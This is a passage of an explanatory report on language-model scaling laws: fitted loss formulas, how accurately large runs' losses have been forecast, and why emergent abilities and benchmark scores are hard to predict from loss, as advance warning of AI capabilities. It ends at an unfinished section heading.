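# Scaling laws as advance warning of AI capabilities, and whether other AI paradigms have them

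## What is a scaling law, and what would make one a warning?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the performance of an AI system to the resources its developers spend on training it. The best-known laws concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to the results, and uses it to estimate how well a far more expensive model will predict text. Because the developer can do this before training the expensive model, the curve might also give advance notice of what that model will be able to do. CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, sets out the hope that people can forecast capabilities and prepare safety measures ahead of time if capabilities keep advancing mainly through scale.

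### Compute, loss and power laws

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are numbers that training adjusts step by step so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each token requires about two operations per parameter for the model's prediction, and about four more to work backwards from the prediction and correct the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

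Cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, is a model's average penalty for predicting the next token imperfectly. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p nats. This is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never fully predictable.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If y = kx^(−a), then log y = log k − a log x, so its graph on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −a.

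### The two standard formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind most modern language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. For compute spent efficiently the relation was

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

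and it held over eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million. The returns are regular and small.

This formula has no floor on loss, so it has to fail somewhere, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated where. Under their formulas, the data needed for efficient training grows slowly with compute, and at some point the compute formula predicts a lower loss than that much data can support. They put this point at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take an order of magnitude, and considered it very far off. DeepMind's language model Gopher used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP less than two years later.

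Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly random. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

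The table applies them to three cases. Gopher and Chinchilla are real models that used about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The last row is a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute. The increase is split evenly between parameters and tokens, so each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

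| Case | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |

Gopher's weakness is in the data term because it was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. As expected, Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. The loss therefore depends on both the amount of compute and how the developer divides it between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending a tenfold increase in compute mostly on size, with 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both in equal proportion, which became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic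 Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule is optimal only for getting the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of its model may prefer a smaller one, which is cheaper to run.

The loss falls by only 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86, compared with 11% in the earlier formula, because the floor does not move. The part of the loss above the floor falls by 29%, from 0.25 to 0.17. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the general rule that, with the best split, this part is itself a power law in compute, with exponent ab/(a + b), here about 0.15. L − E, rather than L, is therefore a straight line on logarithmic axes. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to about 15.5%. We cannot tell from those two numbers what the better model could do that the other could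 not.

There is some doubt about the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the constants fit them poorly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and gives losses of 1.97 and 1.92 in the worked example. The correction changed the estimated floor more than a tenfold increase in compute changes the loss. The form of the equation survived, and Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe it as arguably still the most popular one.

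### Systems without a next-token loss

A chess program or a robot predicts no text, so researchers need other measures. For two-player games the usual one is the Elo rating, a relative score from which one can calculate the chance that one player beats another. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the pool of players who produced them, so a rating of 3,000 in one pool can't be compared with a rating of 3,000 in another.

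Many such systems are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), a trial-and-error method that rewards good outcomes and makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. Developers also apply RL to language models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

### From a curve to a warning

Developers have claimed from early on that prediction benefits safety. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), having a sense of a model's capabilities before training it can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. In *GPT-4*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI called the ability to predict and prepare for future capabilities "critical for safety". A fitted loss curve needs four links before it can warn anyone of a capability.

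The first link, from compute to loss, is the one the formulas above describe, and developers have checked it against real training runs. Finding an accurate law still requires enough tuning. Lourie's team fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying how many hyperparameter settings they tried (choices the developer makes before training, such as the learning rate). They found an accurate law with 256 settings per model size, but no visible law with 4. Even good data can leave predictions at larger scales uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs and found alternative curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. At up to 300 times the largest training compute, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

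The formulas also cover only pretraining. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. But developers now get substantial gains from later stages.

To warn of a capability, a scaling law has to connect loss to what a model can do, such as write working software or plan an attack. Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular task, so a small change in it can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* uses a simple calculation to show how much a small gain can matter. If a task takes 1,000 steps and each must be right, a model with 99.9% reliability per step finishes it 37% of the time, and one with 99.99% finishes it 90% of the time. Kaplan and colleagues recognized the difficulty of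 inferring capabilities from loss in 2020 and compared it to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies lie behind it. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, and researchers disagree about how unpredictable these emergent abilities are.

Even a scaling law that perfectly predicted capability from compute would not predict when a capability will arrive. The date depends on how fast budgets and methods improve, and on someone deciding to pay for the training run. Suppose a capability needs a run 100 times larger than today's largest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a fivefold annual increase in training compute, which would reach that size in just under three years. Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. The report's estimate for language models is a threefold gain each year, though the data are consistent with anything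 from twofold to sixfold. If those gains multiply with the growth in compute, the wait shrinks to between 1.4 and 2 years. None of these rates comes from a scaling law, and all of them can change. For example, the same report gives an expected cost of $1–10 billion for next-generation runs, and investors could stop paying for them.

The last link is that someone has to make the forecast before the event, and the people who must act on it have to know about it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss in advance, but the public learned of the prediction only when OpenAI announced the finished model, so it could serve as a warning inside the company but not to regulators. *Retrospective on GPT predictions after the release of GPT-4* describes predictions of the model's properties and capabilities that its author, an outsider, posted publicly in February 2023, a month before the release. They were based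 on scaling laws and what was known of earlier models. Anyone can read such a forecast, but it rests on guesses about the model's size and data that the developer does not have to make.

### Laws and trends

In this report, a scaling law describes how the results of one training method change with compute, model size or data. An experimenter can test it by holding the method fixed and changing the scale. It is still an observed pattern, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. People often use the term more loosely, for any rising line on a chart of AI progress.

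A trend describes how a whole field changes over the years. The most-cited example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's chart plots this horizon against each model's release date, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Each point can come from a different company with a different method and budget, so the line reflects the combined effect of everything that changed between releases, including inventions that no scaling law covered.

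A trend in time horizons is useful for warning because it measures something closer to a capability than loss does, and it comes with dates, so it avoids the steps at which a scaling law is weakest. But nothing keeps its rate constant. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, which means the doubling time fell from roughly seven and a half months to three and a half. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar break in April 2024 on a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score began to rise almost twice as fast. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with the leading laboratories' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

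The break appears on both measures, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one chart. It can also cause large forecasting errors. Someone who extended the older time-horizon trend by two years would have expected a ninefold increase, while the newer rate gives a hundredfold increase. Starting from one hour, the older rate leads to nine hours, a long working day, and the newer rate leads to 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. A scaling law for pretraining could have been exactly right throughout those two years without revealing the error, because it didn't cover the methods that changed the slope.

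## How accurately can a language model's loss be predicted before training?

Developers can test a scaling law by predicting the loss of a large training run, then carrying out the run and comparing the result with the prediction. In the best-documented case, the prediction was off by 0.2%. Others have been off by several percent, which is a large error because a tenfold increase in compute changes the loss by only about 4%.

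### How developers make a forecast

The developer first fixes a recipe, which consists of the network design, the data, and rules for setting the hyperparameters at any size. The small models follow the same recipe, as scaled-down copies of the large one. Delphi, an openly documented family of language models from 2026, uses such a recipe. It turns any compute budget into a complete configuration, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models. One rule multiplies the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run on 600 billion tokens, this rule alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its reference value.

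The developer then trains a ladder of small models, with different sizes at each of several compute budgets. A larger model gets fewer tokens for the same compute, so as size increases, the loss falls and then rises. The size with the lowest loss is the best for that budget. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that Delphi's ladder had 81 runs at seven budgets, from 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

Tuning hyperparameters can take far more runs than the ladder itself. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) counts 3,737 runs in Delphi's hyperparameter sweep. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, have fitted scaling laws for the best hyperparameter values so they can extrapolate those too.

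To fit the curve, software searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The search can stop at constants that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, so *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) restarts it from many random points. Hoffmann's team estimated the best model size in three ways, listed in Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026): varying the number of tokens for fixed model sizes, comparing sizes at fixed compute, and fitting the full formula for loss. Fitting the full formula requires small models trained with different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, the size term and the data term shrink together, and many different pairs of constants fit equally well.

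Accuracy also depends on which runs the law is fitted to. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), including the high-loss runs from a set of 221 pilot runs made the fitted slope steeper. When the researchers used the law to choose among larger models, dropping those runs reduced the average gap in loss between the chosen model and the best available one from 0.091 to 0.039 nats.

Fitting a scaling law involves so many choices that a developer who already knows the final loss can easily find a curve that matches it. A forecast is therefore much better evidence if the developer registers it before the large run ends. The usual measure of accuracy is the absolute relative error, which is the gap between predicted and observed loss as a share of the observed loss. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a project that used this measure to compare more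 than 1,000 scaling laws fitted to 485 existing models.

### Forecasts tested against large runs

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated the furthest. The company fitted L = aC^b + c to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The smallest used about a ten-billionth, judging by the range in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and tested it on internal code that the model had not seen in training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the result as having "high accuracy" but gives no error figure. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders can check little of the forecast.

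For its largest Llama 3 model, Meta extrapolated from smaller training runs to one with about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP. Extending the fit to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion parameters because, at large budgets, the loss barely changes with model size near the optimum. It published no error for the final loss. The check it did publish was of a benchmark forecast, which slightly underestimated the finished model's performance.

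For Delphi, the open project Marin registered a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The training run used 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times as much as the largest of the smaller runs used to make the forecast, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

The same project has since moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, came within 1% of the loss registered before training. In theory, the new design also needed 6.7 times less compute than the Delphi recipe. Even if Delphi's law was accurate for Delphi models, someone relying on it would have greatly overestimated the compute soon needed to reach a given loss.

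Marin's largest run so far has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. It used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 25 times as much compute as Delphi's largest run. Before it finished, Li and Liu tested the project's official law, which extrapolates from four smaller runs, against 14 measurements from the first 15% of training. The law was off by 0.058 nats on average. Their own forecast was off by only 0.022 nats, but it also used the run's first five measurements. Without those, its error was 0.079 nats, larger than the official law's. These comparisons don't test the forecast of the final loss, but they do suggest that a little data from the run itself can make a forecast much more accurate, though that data is available only after training has started.

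Few other cases are public. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says that laboratories rarely share such data. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the month after OpenAI released its own. Both are records of past losses, so they don't show how well either company had predicted them.

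### Why published laws have been wrong

The best-known failure was in predicting the best model size for a given amount of training compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best size grows as C^0.71, while Hoffmann's team later found roughly C^0.5. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model becomes about 135 times as large under the first rule and 32 times as large under the second. Meta's Llama 3 experiments supported Hoffmann's result. They found that the best number of training tokens grows as C^0.53, which implies that the best model size grows as about C^0.47.

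According to Lourie and colleagues, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the disagreement to three details of the experiments. The first was whether to count the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This table holds about 6% of the parameters in the 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model, but it would hold about 45% in a version with the same vocabulary, an eighth of the width and only four layers. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with compute. The second was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. A long warm-up takes up a larger share of a short run, so it handicaps the smallest experiments. The third was that the best hyperparameters change with scale. All three distort the results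 most for small models, which determine the slope.

Lourie's team found that the way parameters are counted matters less than this history suggests. They tried six ways and got a reasonable scaling law for loss with each.

By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about 30% of its compute. The mistaken law therefore overestimated the compute needed to reach that level of performance, which is the dangerous direction of error for anyone using it as a warning.

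Hoffmann's constants turned out to be off because they were rounded too coarsely and the search for them stopped too soon. Rounding matters because the exponents apply to enormous numbers. Rounding to two decimal places can shift an exponent by up to 0.005. For Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, a shift of that size in the data exponent changes the data term by about 15%, or 0.02 nats, which is a quarter to a third of the reduction in loss from using ten times the compute. Stopping the search early has a similar effect, because the software reports constants before it has found the best fit.

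A formula with the wrong form can predict loss poorly even when it is fitted well. *Skaling* (2026) refitted several formulas to training runs that used little compute, then used them to predict the loss of 112 runs that used much more. Hoffmann's formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, had an average error of about 2.3%. A new formula that lets the two terms interact had an error of 0.6%. The error of Hoffmann's formula was largest, at 3.5%, for models close to the best ratio of data to size, where developers have most reason to use it.

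### Small errors in loss and large errors in compute

Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a small error in predicted loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. The table covers cases where a model's loss turns out lower than forecast. It shows how much more compute would have been needed for the same improvement, according to the formula with Hoffmann's published constants at Chinchilla's scale.

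| Loss lower than forecast by | A forecast with an error of this size | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 1.1 times |
| 1% | Marin's 129-billion-parameter model (upper limit) | 1.7 times |
| 2.3% | Hoffmann's formula in *Skaling*, all expensive runs | 3.7 times |
| 3.5% | Hoffmann's formula in *Skaling*, near the best ratio | 8 times |

At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute mentioned earlier, a factor of eight corresponds to about 15 months of growth, and an error of 0.2% corresponds to less than a month.

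The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same flatness as a reason to be unimpressed by scaling laws. If we define accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 means the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would usually regard a method whose compute requirements grow that fast as hopeless. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In any other field, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Ord argues that the laws impressed AI developers because companies could still spend much more, and because the eventual benefits might justify even enormous costs.

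Loss falls slowly as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys the literature and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly every study that fits a power law without a floor. With a floor, the compute needed for each further improvement rises even faster. These poor returns can still be predicted accurately, because a forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the results follow the fitted line, whatever its slope.

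Ord's point matters for judging forecasts. A low percentage error is less impressive than it looks, because even a forecast of no change would have a fairly low error. Under Hoffmann's formula, the loss falls from about 2.45 to 2.01 when compute increases 300-fold, so a forecast of no change would be off by 22%. Delphi did far better, with an error about a hundredth as large. An error of 3.5% over a short extrapolation might be no better than predicting no change.

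### Bends beyond the fitted range

All of these forecasts assume that the curve keeps its shape. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With a single bend it is

L = a + b·C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the floor, d is the compute at which the bend occurs, and f is how gradual the bend is. Well below d, the last factor is nearly 1, so the loss above the floor follows an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. Each further bend needs three more constants. *Practical Scaling Laws* found that, of the formulas it compared, only this one could fit a loss that gets worse as models grow.

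Suppose that c₀ is 0.15 and that progress slows sharply at 10^24 FLOP, with c₁ = −0.1 and f = 0.5. A developer whose largest small run uses 10^22 FLOP has almost no chance of noticing, because at that scale the bend raises the part of the loss above the floor by only 0.0005%, far too little to measure. At 10^26 FLOP, it raises that part by 58%. A bend towards faster progress would be just as hard to detect. More small runs would not help, and neither would the more flexible formula, because the software could put d anywhere beyond the data and fit the points equally well.

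Only a gradual bend gives any advance warning. With f = 2, the loss above the floor would already be about 2% higher at 10^22 FLOP than it would be without the bend. Careful measurements might detect this difference, but the fitted curve could also account for it with a different floor.

The extra flexibility of broken laws doesn't make them reliable when the recipe changes, either. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used them to predict scores on individual tasks. Even with the true loss as an input, the errors were about four times as large for unfamiliar model families as for new runs of familiar ones. The long extrapolations from OpenAI and Marin have so far shown no serious bend in loss. This gives some reason to expect the next tenfold increase to go smoothly, but we can't confirm that from the small runs alone.

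### How far very small runs can be trusted

Fitting a scaling law would take much less compute if tiny models were enough. A single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if data grow in proportion to model size. Lourie and colleagues found a law at this smaller scale only after heavy tuning, because good hyperparameter settings are rarer in small models. Of the settings they tried, 7.9% came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also cut the law's squared error on larger test models by 98%.

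Their law, fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters, worked for a model of 268 million, which took about 60 times the compute. It became unreliable for still larger models. When they repeated the fit with fresh samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because the estimated loss floor varied. Tiny models have losses far above the floor, so their results help little in estimating it.

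Whether two models are assumed to share a loss floor can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie's team compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the signals passing between layers. One version did worse in every test. Extrapolation predicted that it would eventually overtake the other at larger scales if each had its own floor, but would never catch up if they shared one. The team advises trusting a scaling law most near its data and not choosing a design by extrapolation alone.

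An outsider with a small budget has to extrapolate a long way to predict a frontier model's loss. Training a model with 34 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used roughly 270 million times as much.

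## Does a predicted loss reveal what the model will be able to do?

A predicted loss only partly reveals what a model will be able to do. Models with lower loss tend to do better on average over many tasks, but a particular ability can appear without warning. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

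Their clearest example is arithmetic. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. The Gopher models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%.

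In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The score stays near chance up to some amount of compute and then climbs. That amount can differ between model families. On one arithmetic test, scores began to climb at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 models and about 10^23 FLOP for Google's LaMDA models.

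Flat benchmark scores can mislead even the people who trained the models. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network design or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the ordinary left-to-right design and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute. Before PaLM, an observer could not have told from the scores whether the ability was close or out of reach.

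### Do the jumps come from the way of scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task needs an answer of L tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of p. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. The loss on each token is −ln p, so this chance equals e^(−L × loss). The table gives values for a ten-token answer.

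| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Progress that is visible from the start when researchers count wrong tokens looks like nothing followed by a leap when they give credit only for perfect answers. The size of the test also matters. On 100 questions, the first model has a 91% chance of scoring zero, while on 10,000 it would get about ten right and its weak ability would show. If answers have three digits and every digit must be right, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition would require accuracy per digit to rise from about 43% to 93%, which is still a big improvement but much less mysterious.

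Schaeffer's team tested the idea by asking GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but when the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would need correcting, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of test questions, every model beat chance even on whole answers. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the team found that over 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. They also created jumps in image networks by picking a harsh enough metric.

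Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about models suddenly gaining new abilities. I don't think this evidence justifies going that far.

A smooth metric gives a warning only if someone chose both the metric and the task in advance. But Schaeffer's team rescored abilities that other researchers had already discovered.

Forecasters also have to convert a smooth measure back into the result people care about. A program with one wrong token in ten usually won't run, so they have to predict whole answers, and small errors in the forecast per token become larger errors in the forecast for the whole answer. If the forecast probability of getting each token right is 0.93 and the true one is 0.90, the forecast success rate on ten tokens is 48% instead of 35%. Wei and colleagues had already run into this problem on six emergent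 tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that the dispute over metrics misses the point, because a network's abilities arise from the interaction of its parts and nobody can derive them from single neurons. Even if he is right, those abilities may still be predictable, just as the pressure of a gas follows a simple law although it is not a property of any one molecule.

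### What OpenAI could and could not foresee about GPT-4

OpenAI used a smooth metric in advance. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and fitted

−average(ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

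to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm makes progress visible while pass rates are still tiny. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the left side of the formula halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Over a thousandfold increase, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 3%, then 18%, then 42%. Someone who gave each model only a few attempts would think the ability had come from nowhere.

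OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The report publishes the result for the third-easiest group. That prediction was very accurate, though the report gives no error figure. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This is good evidence that a developer can forecast an ability its small models already have in a weak form. The method depends on that weak form, because OpenAI could only use problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. It made no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, which matter most to someone looking for new abilities.

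The same report includes a task, called hindsight neglect, on which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The task is to judge whether a bet was a good decision. For example, someone has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, takes the bet and wins. The decision was still a bad one, because the expected result was a loss of $88. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the model first sees a few solved examples in which all the good bets won and all the bad bets lost, and then has to judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. The examples are correct, but they fit the rule of judging a bet by its outcome as well as the rule of judging it by its odds.

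The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen with scale in earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of capabilities that remain hard to predict. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. If the task had measured a dangerous ability, the same mistake would have led the forecaster to rule out that ability just before a model gained it.

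### Wrong answers that compete with the right one

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They ran five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

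On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, rose reliably with compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Grading the test also requires comparing the correct answer with the wrong options, and after that comparison only 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

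Accuracy is hard to predict from the loss on the correct answer because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same.

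A model can therefore give the correct answer more probability and still get the question wrong. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the most likely wrong answer 0.2, while a larger model gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the larger model gets the question wrong. This is realistic, because Schaeffer's team found that larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct answer and the listed wrong answers. Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably cancel these shifts, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only on questions where one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer.

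This result weakens the remedy from 2023. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but it did not restore the lost correlation here because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The 2024 study found some regularity in these probabilities, but for a given probability of the correct answer, they could vary by several orders of magnitude.

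### How many tasks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to find out how common these failures are. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether the scores followed a simple curve,

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x is the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. On the other 28, the scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, were too noisy to use or showed no trend at all.

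The choice of text for measuring the loss also made a difference. The earlier study had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the two sets of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, training on C4 looked much better. On another test, CoQA, changing the text reversed which collection looked better. A loss forecast therefore applies to only one kind of text, which may have little to do with the ability in question.

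Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where some behaved differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ scores showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it.

The BoolQ example suggests that some of the 61% were failures of the experiment rather than of the underlying regularity. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might help. Their figure is a share of well-known benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how likely a forecast of a new and dangerous ability is to succeed. It does show that a developer can't assume, without checking, that a task will follow a curve. The 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues notes that Gadre's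 group found clearer trends when they averaged dozens of benchmarks, which fits the comparison with the weather.

### Methods that forecast better

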